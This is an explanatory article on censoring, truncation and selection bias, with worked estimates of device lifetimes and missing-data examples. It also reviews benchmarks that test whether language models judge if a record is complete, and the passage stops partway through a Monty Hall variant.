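# Do language models recognise and correct for censoring and selection in the data they reason over?

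## Censoring, truncation and selection, and how they are corrected

The data an analyst sees have usually been filtered. A bank learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. A clinical study ends while some of its patients are still alive, and a business directory lists only firms that are still trading. The selection rule is the process that determines which cases, or which values, end up in the data. It may be deliberate, like a study's entry criteria, or accidental, like a weighing scale with flat batteries. An analyst who treats the observed cases as all the cases gets a naive estimate. This estimate is sometimes good, but it goes wrong when the selection rule depends on the quantity of interest, and more data of the same kind do not fix it. Arruda, Chervet and colleagues (2026) note in *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* that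 random error shrinks as a study grows, so selection bias can become the main source of error in large studies.

Large language models now read tables, summarise research and run analyses for people who may never ask how the data came about. A model can go wrong simply by averaging the numbers it is given. Working out the right answer to check it against requires some statistics, most of it old and none of it specific to AI.

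### Values cut off and cases left out

Censoring means that a case is in the data, but the analyst knows only that its value lies beyond some limit. The textbook chapter *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis* gives the example of a manufacturer that starts testing twelve phones continuously on 1 January. By 31 December, three have failed. The other nine still work, so their lifetimes exceed 365 days by an unknown amount. Censoring also occurs in a cancer study when a patient moves away and loses contact with the researchers.

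According to the chapter, dropping the nine phones and averaging the three failure times is invalid because the dropped phones lasted the longest, so the average underestimates how long the phones last. Waiting for every phone to fail would be valid, but the product would reach the market too late.

Under truncation, cases beyond some limit are absent from the data, and their number is unknown. *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical follow-up study of heart transplants that begins three years after the operations. Only patients who are still alive can enrol, so those who died in the first three years are missing from the new data. A standard survival model fitted to the enrolled patients substantially overestimates how long the transplanted heart will last for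 some of them.

So with censoring the analyst can at least count the cases whose values are hidden. That difference is enough to change the arithmetic completely.

### Four failure times, worked three ways

Suppose that four devices fail after 2, 4, 5 and 9 months, and someone wants the mean life of devices of this kind.

Statisticians usually start from a likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under a model, treated as a function of the model's unknown parameter. The maximum likelihood estimate is the parameter value that makes the data most probable. The simplest model for lifetimes is the exponential distribution, in which a working device is equally likely to fail in the next month whatever its age. If the mean life is θ, the density of failure at age t is (1/θ) · exp(−t/θ), and the probability of surviving past t is exp(−t/θ).

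If the four devices are the only ones, the likelihood is the product of four densities. The failure times add up to 20 months, so the likelihood is highest at θ = 20/4, and the estimate is the ordinary average, 5 months.

Suppose that six more devices were on test and still worked when observation stopped at 12 months. Their failure times are unknown, so the analyst has no density to enter for them. Instead, the analyst multiplies in the probability that each survived 12 months, exp(−12/θ). *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis* gives the general rule, which is to use a density for every observed failure and a survival probability for every censored case. With an exponential model, the estimate of θ is the total time on test divided by the number of failures, which here is (20 + 72) / 4 = 23 months.

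Finally, suppose that the numbers come from a repair shop that logs only devices failing within 12 months, and that nobody knows how many others customers bought. A device can appear in the log only if it fails in time, and the probability of that is 1 − exp(−12/θ). The analyst therefore divides each density by this probability of inclusion. The resulting likelihood peaks where the mean of the truncated distribution equals the observed mean:

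θ − 12 / (exp(12/θ) − 1) = 5

Zilberstein and colleagues prove a more general version of the expression on the left, for lifetimes that may fall in several separate windows. The equation can't be rearranged to isolate θ, but a quick numerical solution gives about 11.8 months.

| Selection rule | Likelihood | Estimated mean life |
|---|---|---|
| All the devices failed, and all are in the record | exp(−20/θ) / θ⁴ | 5 months |
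| Six other devices were still working at 12 months | exp(−20/θ) / θ⁴ × exp(−72/θ) | 23 months |
| Devices that outlast 12 months never enter the record | exp(−20/θ) / θ⁴ ÷ (1 − exp(−12/θ))⁴ | about 11.8 months |

The same four failure times have three correct answers, depending only on the selection rule. Truncation gives a lower mean life than censoring, even though it hides the long-lived devices completely, because the truncated data imply fewer survivors. At a mean life of 11.8 months, roughly 64% of devices fail within a year, so four logged failures suggest about two survivors that nobody logged, whereas the censored record contains six.

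The three estimates also differ considerably in reliability. If the last device had failed at 11 months instead of 9, the complete-record estimate would rise from 5 months to 5.5 and the censored estimate from 23 to 23.5, but the truncated estimate would double to about 23.9. The truncated estimate is finite only when the observed mean is below 6 months, the middle of the window. At or above 6 months, the failures look evenly spread across the year or bunched towards its end, and the best-fitting failure rate is zero. Even with the original failure times, a mean life of 11.8 months makes them only about 1.2 times as probable as a failure rate near zero does. In simulations of severely truncated exponential data, Suich and Rutemiller (1982) found that maximum likelihood frequently gave a failure rate of zero even for large samples, so they proposed other estimators. The censored estimate of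 23 months is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 68 months by an approximation given in *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis*.

The same holds for other data. NTNU's *Exercise 6*, from a Norwegian university course in lifetime analysis, has students fit an exponential distribution to failures observed before time 10. The estimated mean is 19.25 if the surviving items are recorded as censored, and 10.96 if the sample contains only items that failed before time 10.

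All these figures assume that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, which is often wrong. In the textbook chapter, the exponential fits a set of ball-bearing lifetimes very poorly, as one might expect of parts that wear out. The censored estimate also assumes that observation stopped for reasons unrelated to how close each device was to failing. That holds if the test ends on a fixed date, but not if a technician removes devices when they start to rattle.

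### Survivors, approved loans and clinic patients

Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only the cases that passed a filter. People who say that builders used to do better work are often looking only at the old houses that were good enough to keep. In the best-known example, the statistician Abraham Wald examined damage to bombers that had returned from missions during the Second World War. He advised putting armour where these planes had the fewest holes, because planes hit in those places had mostly not come back. Publication bias works the same way. Studies with significant or favourable results are more likely to be published, so journal readers see a filtered set of experiments.

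In other settings, the data include every case but record outcomes only for those that an earlier decision allowed to proceed. Such outcomes are called selective labels. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning to improve its small loans. Repayment data existed only for loans that human officers had approved. When the software would have refused one of these loans, the company could use the repayment record to check which decision was right. It had no such record for loans that the software would have granted but an officer had refused. The company could therefore measure the benefit of stricter lending but not of more generous lending, which was half the purpose of the exercise.

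In Berkson's paradox, two unrelated causes look related because an analyst studies only cases that show their shared effect. In a hypothetical example from *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, medical students look for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which are assumed to be unrelated. Half the class reads the charts of 10,000 random patients and finds no association. The other half reads only the charts of patients seen at the rheumatology clinic and concludes that gout may protect against rheumatoid arthritis.

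Suppose that gout and arthritis each affect one person in ten, independently, in a population of 10,000, and that a clinic sees everyone who has at least one of them and nobody else. In the population, 1,000 people have gout, 1,000 have arthritis and 100 have both, so the clinic sees 1,900 people. Of its 1,000 patients with gout, 10% have arthritis. All of its 900 patients without gout have arthritis, because the clinic only sees people with at least one of the two conditions. This selection produces a strong negative association within the clinic, although the conditions are independent in the population. *A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems* gives a milder example from Hollywood, where if either talent or good looks can make an actor successful, the two will tend to look like substitutes among successful actors.

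Epidemiologists call a variable such as clinic attendance or stardom a collider, because two arrows meet at it in a diagram of causes. A larger sample of clinic patients would only make the false association look more certain.

### Three kinds of missing value

Often no row is missing from a table, but some of the cells are empty. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified such gaps by what the chance of a gap depends on. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, part of an online book on missing data, illustrates his scheme with a weighing scale.

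Values are missing completely at random if every case is equally likely to have a missing value. For example, a scale's batteries might run out one afternoon, so that the weights from that afternoon are missing. The average of the remaining weights is still unbiased, though it comes from a smaller sample.

Values are missing at random, a misleading name, if the chance of a gap depends only on things the analyst has recorded. For example, the scale may fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, with the surface recorded for each weighing. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* gives the example of a calculus course in which students who score badly on a first test are more likely to drop out before the final one. The average final score of those who stay is therefore too high for the whole class. But if dropping out depends only on the first score, the students who stayed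 are a fair sample of everyone with the same first score. An analyst can then estimate the class average by averaging the final scores within each first-score group and weighting each group by its original size.

Values are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. For example, a scale might fail more often under heavy objects. *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* gives the example of patients who skip a health questionnaire when they feel ill. Grouping patients by recorded facts does not remove the bias, because within each group those who did not answer are on average sicker than those who did.

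In symbols, Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, writes R for the pattern of what the analyst sees and splits the full data X into an observed and a missing part. Missing at random means that

P(R | X_observed, X_missing) = P(R | X_observed)

so that, once the observed part is known, the missing part makes no further difference to the chance of a gap. The six surviving devices fail this condition if one regards their exact lifetimes as the missing values, since a lifetime is missing precisely because it is long. The analysis works all the same, because the analyst knows the rule exactly (observation ended at 12 months) and can write it into the likelihood. What makes most real cases of this kind hard is that nobody knows the rule.

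### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

If the analyst knows how likely each case was to enter the data, and every kind of case had some chance of entering, inverse probability weighting can correct for the selection. It counts each observed case 1/p times, where p is the case's probability of inclusion. A person who had a one in four chance of being in the sample counts as four people.

Arruda and colleagues mention a survey of past infection in which women are less likely to take part but more likely to have been infected. In an invented example, 20% of 1,000 women and 10% of 1,000 men have been infected, so the true rate is 15%. A quarter of the women and half of the men take part. The sample has 250 women, 50 of whom have been infected, and 500 men, 50 of whom have been infected, so the naive estimate is 100/750, or 13.3%. Weighting each woman by 4 and each man by 2 gives (200 + 100)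 / 2,000, which recovers the true rate of 15%.

The method needs each case's probability of inclusion, and it can only use probabilities that depend on recorded facts, such as sex in the survey. If infected women also stayed away more often than other women, the weights above would leave part of the bias in place. The method also requires every kind of case to have had some chance of inclusion. In the repair shop's log, a device that lasts 15 months had none, so reweighting the logged devices can't account for it. The truncated estimate of 11.8 months avoids this problem by assuming that the exponential curve continues past the edge of the window, which can't be tested with the log.

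Missing outcomes cause further problems. Arruda and colleagues worked with the KoCo19 study, which tracked antibodies to the COVID-19 virus in Munich over five rounds, with more test results missing as the rounds went on. Their method simulates the epidemic and the selection together many times, and trains a neural network to estimate the infection rate from a filtered sample. On 1,000 simulated data sets with known answers, it was more accurate than weighting, which used only complete cases. When the simulation had no missing test results, the two methods agreed. On the real data, they broadly agreed in the first two rounds and then diverged. Weighting put the infection rate at 6.70% in round three and 11.19% in round five, while the simulation method put it at 5.96% and 11.73%. The true rates in Munich are unknown, so the evidence for the simulation method comes from the simulated data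 and depends on the selection rule its designers built in.

Economists often use another classical tool, the Heckman correction, which models the chance of selection and the outcome jointly. It too requires the analyst to assume a particular form for the selection process.

### What the data cannot settle

Every correction so far has used something that was not in the numbers: a known end date, a known rate of participation, an assumed curve. This is unavoidable when selection depends on unseen values. Suppose that a clinic sends a questionnaire to 100 patients, 60 reply, and 30 of those report poor health. The share of all patients in poor health is

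P(poor) = P(poor | replied) × P(replied) + P(poor | silent) × P(silent)

The replies give three of the four quantities on the right (0.5, 0.6 and 0.4), but not the share of the 40 silent patients who are unwell. If none of them is unwell, the answer is 30%, and if all of them are, it is 70%. Every value in between fits the returned forms equally well. Sending out a thousand times as many forms would not narrow the range if the same proportion came back.

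*The current practice of handling and reporting missing outcome data*, a review of patient questionnaires in clinical trials, states that the available data can never show which kind of missingness applies. It concludes that researchers must vary their assumptions and report how much the result changes. Cui makes the corresponding point about censoring. The record is derived from a fuller set of facts, and different sets of facts can produce the same record. Unless censoring is independent of the lifetimes, one list of failure and censoring times is compatible with different scientific explanations.

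Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value. Whether it is identified depends on the question as well as the data. Without the exponential assumption, we still know that 40% of the ten devices failed within a year and that their median life is above 12 months, since six of them lasted that long. But we now have only a lower limit for their mean life. If all six survivors had failed the moment observation stopped, the mean would be 92/10, or 9.2 months, and the record gives no upper limit. The repair shop's log doesn't identify even the share that failed within a year, because the shop doesn't know how many devices are still running.

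Narrowing such a range requires knowledge from elsewhere. A mild assumption about direction can help. If the silent patients are at least as unwell as those who replied, the clinic's range shrinks from 30–70% to 50–70%. Another source of data can also help. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest taking the basic survival curve from a large disease registry and using the smaller, truncated study only to estimate how patients' characteristics shift it. They show that if the analyst has to learn the survival curve from the truncated data as well, the problem can lose its unique solution, and even when it has one, an algorithm can settle on a wrong one. A clinic could also telephone some of the silent patients. If none of this is possible, an analyst can run what-if analyses under several selection rules, or work out the extremes, as a lender does by supposing that every refused applicant would have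 defaulted and then that none would.

The right answer to a selection problem may therefore be a range, or a statement that the question cannot be answered from the data. In those cases, a single confident figure would be an error, even if it came from a sophisticated method.

### The other "selection bias"

The phrase "selection bias" has more than one meaning even within statistics. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that descriptive epidemiologists have used it for errors in drawing a representative sample, while researchers in causal inference use it more specifically for the distortion in Berkson's paradox. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* lists it with sampling bias, ascertainment bias and Berkson's paradox as names for much the same thing.

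Papers on language models often use "selection bias" in an unrelated sense. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) use it for a model's tendency to pick certain option letters in multiple-choice tests. They tested 20 models, all long since superseded. When they moved every correct answer on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, to option A, the accuracy of llama-30B rose from 53.1% to 68.2%. When they moved every correct answer to D, it fell to 41.2%. They traced the effect mainly to a preference for the letters themselves, and removing the letters reduced it sharply in most cases.

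Later work often calls this position bias, and the findings have changed since 2023. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias is much weaker in larger models and that asking a model to think step by step reduces it further in almost every model tested. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examines models that write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them, and reports that some larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, were strongly biased in where they placed the correct answer. Neither result shows whether a model can handle filtered data, because a model could be unaffected by option letters and still average four failure times without accounting for the other devices.

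### Noticing a filter and adjusting for it

Handling selection takes two abilities that are easily confused. Recognition is noticing, without being told, that a selection rule could have distorted the data. Correction is changing the estimate, range or conclusion by the amount the selection rule justifies. A person can have either ability without the other. For example, someone may remark that the device record probably suffers from survivorship bias and still report a mean life of 5 months. Another person may easily compute 23 months once told that six devices were still running at 12 months, but would never have thought to ask.

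Censoring and selection can seldom be recognised from the numbers alone. The four failure times are identical under all three selection rules, and Arruda and colleagues observe that standard checks of whether a model fits its data cannot reveal a bias that selection introduced. The evidence has to come from a description of how the data were collected, or from general knowledge, such as that tests end, repair shops receive only broken devices, and sick people skip forms. Cui therefore has analysts list the filters (eligibility, sampling, censoring, missingness, processing) before they write down any likelihood.

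Over-correction is adjusting for selection that is absent, or adjusting by too much. If the four devices were the only ones ever made, 23 months would be as much a mistake as 5 months is when six others are still running. Over-correction matters a good deal for judging language models, because they have been trained on many retellings of the story about Wald's bombers. A model that mentioned survivorship bias whenever it was given a list of successes would seem to recognise selection in every problem that contains a filter. Only problems without a filter would reveal the error. The natural remedy is to use matched pairs of test items, which have the same observed data but different selection rules, and so different right answers. Two rows of the device table already form such a pair.

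## Telling a complete record from a partial one

The first step in correcting for a filter is to check whether the record covers everything the question is about. Suppose someone asks a model whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and the model has a list of titles without that phrase. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the titles alone don't determine the answer. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is no. If it holds the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown, because the conference had other papers. If it is the official index of the main track, the answer is also unknown, because the index is complete for that track but the question covers all tracks.

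The general rule is that absence supports "no" only if the evidence is complete for some scope, and that scope contains the scope of the question. Write S(q) for the scope of the question and S(E) for the scope of the evidence. When the evidence doesn't mention the thing asked about, the answer is

- "no" if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E)
- "unknown" otherwise.

In many selection problems, the data resemble the main-track index. The repair shop's log in the previous section may be a complete list of the devices that failed within 12 months, but we can't tell from it whether any devices lasted longer.

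The rule is strict, because an incomplete list can still be good evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that exactly one paper has the phrase in its title, and otherwise none does. If the list contains a random 90% of the titles and none matches, the chance that a matching paper exists falls to about 9%. A sensible analyst would then say "probably not". The rule only determines when a flat "no" is justified, and Min and colleagues offer their models no intermediate answer.

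### Changing the coverage and nothing else

The CROWN-QA benchmark has a synthetic part with 2,500 matched pairs. The questions concern student records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal and policy rules, and proceedings or catalogues. Both members of a pair have the same question and the same listed facts, which never include the thing asked about. The first member has complete evidence, so the right answer is "certified negative", while the second has evidence that leaves the question open, so the right answer is "unknown". The second member is a partial record in half of the pairs and is complete for the wrong scope in the other half.

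Min and colleagues count two kinds of error. Over-closure is answering "no" when the evidence leaves the question open, and its rate is the share of "unknown" items to which a model answers "no". Under-closure is answering "unknown" when complete evidence justifies "no". They also report paired sensitivity, the share of pairs in which the model gets both members right. Always answering "no" would avoid under-closure and always answering "unknown" would avoid over-closure, but either strategy would score zero on paired sensitivity. Tossing a coin for each answer would score 25%.

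A benchmark that always announced "this is the complete list" would mostly test whether a model can spot that sentence. CROWN-QA therefore signals coverage in four ways:

- An explicit statement, such as "this is the complete list".
- A paraphrase, such as "the official registry of all" items of some kind.
- The type of source alone. In one pair, the same three paper titles come from either "the master index" or "the highlights digest" of a conference.
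- A distraction, in which the text prominently mentions a complete source without thereby establishing that the evidence shown is complete.

Min and colleagues tested three models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, Google's Gemma-4-12B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. With the plainest prompt, over-closure was 37% for Qwen, 41% for Haiku and 76% for Gemma. Under-closure was rarer, at 22% for Qwen, 12% for Haiku and 1% for Gemma. Paired sensitivity was 43% for Qwen, 48% for Haiku and 23% for Gemma, which did slightly worse than coin tosses would.

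Even the plainest prompt contains a strong hint, the instruction to classify "whether the observed absence licenses a negative answer". Someone who asks whether a paper exists gives no such hint. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model judges coverage once a prompt has raised the issue, which is easier than recognition as the previous section defined it.

### When only the type of source gives it away

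All three models did worse on partial records than on records that were complete for the wrong scope. With the plainest prompt, Haiku got both answers right in 69% of the wrong-scope pairs and in 26% of the partial pairs. The figures for Gemma were 44% and 2%.

Accuracy on the partial pairs also depends on the prompt's wording. The table gives the share of these pairs that each model got entirely right when the prompt stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

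| How the text signals coverage | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 94.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Paraphrase | 97.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Type of source only | 8.7% | 15.1% | 6.4% |
| Distracting mention of a complete source | 33.3% | 75.6% | 61.5% |

With this help, the models could clearly apply the rule when they were told how complete the record was. When they had to infer this from the type of source, they nearly always failed, mostly by treating partial records as complete. For example, they treated a highlights digest much like a master index. Across the four main prompts, they were right on 82–100% of the complete records in this group and on 0–28% of the partial ones.

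The right answers here arguably depend on the connotations of a noun. Min and colleagues set the answers by design, inspected a sample by hand, and report no human scores. People might not do perfectly either, since they often neglect evidence they never saw. Still, few readers would expect a "highlights digest" or "briefing summary" to be complete, and no model gave the right answer more than about 32% of the time for any of the four types of partial source under the main prompts.

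This matters because real records seldom come with notes on what is missing. For example, a spreadsheet of a fund manager's current funds usually has no note that the closed ones are left out.

### Rules, reasoning and second looks

Min and colleagues tried several ways to improve the answers. Each cell in the table gives over-closure, under-closure and paired sensitivity, in that order, as rounded percentages over all the synthetic pairs.

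| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37 / 22 / 43 | 41 / 12 / 48 | 76 / 1 / 23 |
| States the rule | 27 / 13 / 60 | 13 / 20 / 67 | 45 / 5 / 51 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28 / 4 / 68 | 12 / 8 / 80 | 25 / 5 / 71 |
| Rule, with "unknown" if in doubt | 13 / 31 / 57 | 12 / 22 / 66 | 31 / 7 / 62 |
| Rule, with a second look at the answer | 9 / 42 / 49 | 17 / 13 / 70 | 52 / 2 / 47 |

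Compared with the plain prompt, stating the rule and asking for reasoning reduced both over-closure and under-closure for Qwen and Haiku. For Gemma, it cut over-closure by two thirds while adding only four points of under-closure. Their conclusion that prompting redistributes errors rather than removing them is therefore a little too pessimistic about total errors.

Their conclusion fits the other prompts better. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" if in doubt halved its over-closure compared with the rule alone, but more than doubled its under-closure, and it got fewer pairs right. Asking Qwen to review its first answer shifted its answers further in the same direction, whereas the same request made Gemma answer "no" more often. Neither prompt is a reliable fix, because its effect varies between models.

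Step-by-step reasoning also did little for the hardest cases, where only the type of source showed that a record was partial. Qwen answered 25% of these correctly with the plain prompt, 20% with the rule, and 16% with the rule and reasoning. Its total improved because of other items, mostly complete records and records with an explicit or paraphrased description of their coverage.

Qwen's results with the second-look prompt show why the paired score is needed. In the group where only the source type revealed the answer, the prompt raised Qwen's accuracy on partial records to 58%. Its accuracy on complete records was 54%, but it got both members right in only 14% of pairs, compared with about 31% if its two answers had been independent. It usually gave the same answer to both members, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling the two kinds of record apart.

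### Where the mistake enters

A model could answer wrongly because it misread the question, misjudged the evidence, or compared the two incorrectly. To distinguish these errors, Min and colleagues had each model fill in a "certificate" with three fields: the scope of the question, what the evidence covers and how completely, and a true-or-false judgement on whether the evidence covers the question. A script then checked the fields in that order and attributed each wrong certificate to the first incorrect field.

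In wrong certificates, the first error was most often in the description of the evidence. This was the case for 50% of Qwen's wrong certificates, 45% of Haiku's and 72% of Gemma's. In about a quarter of each model's wrong certificates, the first error was in the scope of the question. Only 1% of Gemma's errors came from describing both scopes adequately and then drawing the wrong conclusion. Its usual error was to describe a partial source as complete, and "no" followed logically from that description.

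The certificates show what a model writes, which may differ from the computation behind its answer. The script also checks the description of the question first, so it counts a certificate with faults in both descriptions as a question error and may understate how often models misjudge the evidence. Even so, the analysis agrees with the results by type of source. These models mostly got the logic right but could not reliably identify what different sources leave out.

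Filling in the certificate did not reliably help either. Compared with stating the rule, it raised paired sensitivity from 60% to 66% for Qwen and from 67% to 76% for Haiku, but lowered it from 51% to 43% for Gemma.

### Real titles and drug labels

The second part of CROWN-QA has 533 sets built from real documents, each with one question and three extracts that don't contain the phrase asked about. Some sets use drug labels. In one of these, the question is whether the label's section on warnings and precautions contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The first extract is the whole section, the second is a single subsection, and the third is the label's "Highlights", which state that they do not include all the information needed to use the drug. The other sets use titles of language-technology papers. Their extracts are the full indexes of two collections, the full index of only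 one of them, and a subset of titles from both.

All three models did well on the drug labels once the prompt stated the rule and asked for reasoning. They were right at least 94% of the time on the full section, every time on the subsection, and at least 85% of the time on the Highlights, which include a notice that they are incomplete.

The paper titles were harder. With the same prompt, accuracy was 89–100% for the two full indexes and 94–100% for the single index, but for the subset of titles it was 67% for Qwen, 28% for Haiku and 3% for Gemma. Without the step-by-step reasoning, the stated rule led Qwen to answer "unknown" to every question about paper titles, including those with complete evidence, and Gemma to answer "no" to nearly all of them.

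The weakness with partial lists therefore does not come only from invented text. Its size is much less certain because it varied so widely between models and prompts.

### Do larger models do better?

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B have roughly 9 and 12 billion parameters, and Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. Their scores are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform, and Min and colleagues report no results for those models.

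*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) is the closest test of larger models. In one of its scenarios, a record shows that a software service passed its tests but has no entry for deployment approval, which the service also needs before it may go live. The prompt gives one of three instructions for interpreting missing facts. Under the first, nothing in the record is complete, so a missing fact is unknown. Under the second, everything is complete, so a missing fact is false. Under the third, only certain listed properties are complete, so a missing fact is false for those properties and unknown for the rest.

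Belardinelli and colleagues tested six models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In 192 of the scenarios, the right answer depends on which of three instructions the model receives. Llama 4 Scout answered 18% of these scenarios correctly under all three instructions, Mistral Small 28%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 69%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 77%, Mistral Medium 3.5 78% and Llama 4 Maverick 99%.

The typical mistake was under-closure, which means failing to treat a missing fact as false when the record is complete. When the prompt listed a property as complete, DeepSeek V4 Pro made this mistake 38% of the time and Mistral Medium 3.5 made it 43% of the time. Neither model made a mistake in the base test when the property was not listed as complete. In a version where the model had to approve, deny or ask for more information, both models asked for more information in more than 20% of the cases they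 should have denied. A test containing only incomplete records would miss this error, just as it would miss over-correction.

So language models don't generally answer "no" too readily. The small models in CROWN-QA did so mostly when the incompleteness was implied, while several larger models were too hesitant even when the prompt stated that the record was complete. The tests also differ in format, so the contrast can't be attributed to model size. Neither size nor release date alone explains the ClosureBench scores, since Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025, beat both DeepSeek V4 models.

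Telling a model what a gap in the data means doesn't guarantee that it will treat the gap that way. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave models small tables in which one decisive field read "NOT_SUPPLIED". The instructions defined this as unknown, not false, and the models could make one tool call to look the value up. Qwen3-32B still gave a settled answer without adequate evidence in 33 of 512 cases. In one of them, it noted that the missing field could change the result but still counted it as a "no". Gemma 4 31B looked the value up every time. This was a small synthetic study of two models, but it suggests that even some models of moderate size can avoid this failure.

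### Spotting removed text is a different skill

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), a better-known test of missing information, gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. The score was F1, which combines the share of listed items that were really missing with the share of missing items that the model listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 71.2%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%, both using extra reasoning. These models are now old, but no newer model is at the top of the public leaderboard on AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* page.

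The models found insertions much more easily than deletions. Three of them scored nearly 99.5% at finding lines added to poems, but between 30% and 74% at finding lines removed. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism in these models can focus on text that is present but has nothing to focus on where text is missing. In support, they found that marking each gap with "<missing line>" raised Llama 4 Maverick's average score from 40% to 62%.

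In AbsenceBench the model has the complete original, so a simple program could find every omission by comparing the two versions. In CROWN-QA the model has no original. It must judge what kind of record it is reading and whether a gap in that record means anything, but it doesn't need to name the missing items. A model could be excellent at comparing two versions of a poem and still mistake a digest of highlights for a full index. Llama 4 Maverick showed the opposite pattern, scoring 40% on AbsenceBench but getting 99% of the ClosureBench scenarios right.

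The result with placeholders suggests that, if the explanation by Fu and colleagues is right, models should notice censoring, which leaves a visible row for each case, more readily than truncation. AbsenceBench did not test this.

Newer models still have trouble noticing omissions when they must work out what should be there. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had models check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below the correct version of the same note, where 0.5 is chance. Eight versions of a GPT-family judge, run without extended reasoning, scored 0.79–0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement and 0.50–0.63 when it was an omission. A Gemini-family judge showed the same pattern. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1, reviewing lists of acceptable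 answers, caught wrongly included items but flagged omissions at a rate indistinguishable from its false-alarm rate.

Fox and colleagues found that rewording the question, or asking it several times, mostly changed how readily the judge flagged a note. As with the prompts in CROWN-QA, this traded one kind of error for another more than it helped the judge tell incomplete notes from complete ones. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one helped, but the more sensitive of their two methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission, and 6% of those without one. Like Cui's list of filters, such a checklist replaces the general question of whether anything is missing with specific things to look for.

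### Searches that stop early

Models that run their own searches also create partial records. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 900 research tasks, many of which require an exhaustive list of answers. To know when to stop, an agent has to distinguish an answer it hasn't found yet from one that doesn't exist. The paper reports that even advanced agents sometimes stopped too early and sometimes padded their lists with doubtful entries. The scores measure how complete and accurate the lists were, so they don't show whether an agent knew its list was incomplete.

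Software can also cut a record before an agent reads it, and often does when tool results are long. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined logs from a service that connects coding agents to other tools, and found no case in which an agent asked for the second page of an over-long result. The paper reports that this did not hold in two other datasets, so it may reflect that service more than agents in general.

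Advice on how to recover may help agents respond to cut-off tool results. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 600 coding runs in which software cut off 518 tool results. The agent's next step was a narrower search 76.9% of the time when the notice included such advice, and 44.0% of the time when it said only that the result had been cut. Only 50 results had the second kind of notice, and the notices were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the cases may explain some of the gap.

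## Working out how the evidence was chosen in short probability problems

An analyst who knows or suspects that data were filtered must then work out what the filter implies. Short probability puzzles are a good test of this step. Most state the selection rule in a sentence or two and have an exact answer, so a wrong reply can't be blamed on missing facts or difficult statistics.

### Two hosts and one goat

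In the Monty Hall problem, there is a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks a door. The host opens one of the other two, reveals a goat, and offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door. In the standard version, set out in *The Role of Mathematical Folk Puzzles in Developing mathematical Thinking* (2025), the host knows where the car is, and switching wins with probability 2/3.

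The host's knowledge matters because it determines the selection rule. In a hypothetical set of 300 games, the contestant first picks the car in 100 and a goat in 200. A host who deliberately avoids the car reveals a goat in all 300 games, so switching wins 200 of them.

If the host instead opens one of the other two doors at random, he reveals the car in about 100 of the 200 games where the contestant picked a goat. A contestant who sees a goat must be in one of the remaining 200 or so games, and switching wins only about 100 of those. The probability that switching wins is now 1/2, although the contestant has seen the same thing as in the first version, so the two versions form a matched pair.

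Both answers follow from Bayes' rule, with the selection rule written in:

P(arrangement | what the host showed) ∝ P(arrangement) × P(what the host showed | arrangement, host's rule)

A contestant who thinks "two doors are left, so the odds are even" has left out the last factor. This reasoning happens to give the right answer when the host picks a door at random, but it gives the wrong one when the host knows where the prize is.

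### A sheep worth more than the car

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, gave models a version of the Monty Hall problem that reverses the usual answer, which is to switch. Two sheep replace the goats, and one of them belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back. The contestant wants this "golden" sheep and can recognise it, but the host can't. The host opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, picking at random if there are two. The contestant sees an ordinary sheep and must decide whether to switch.

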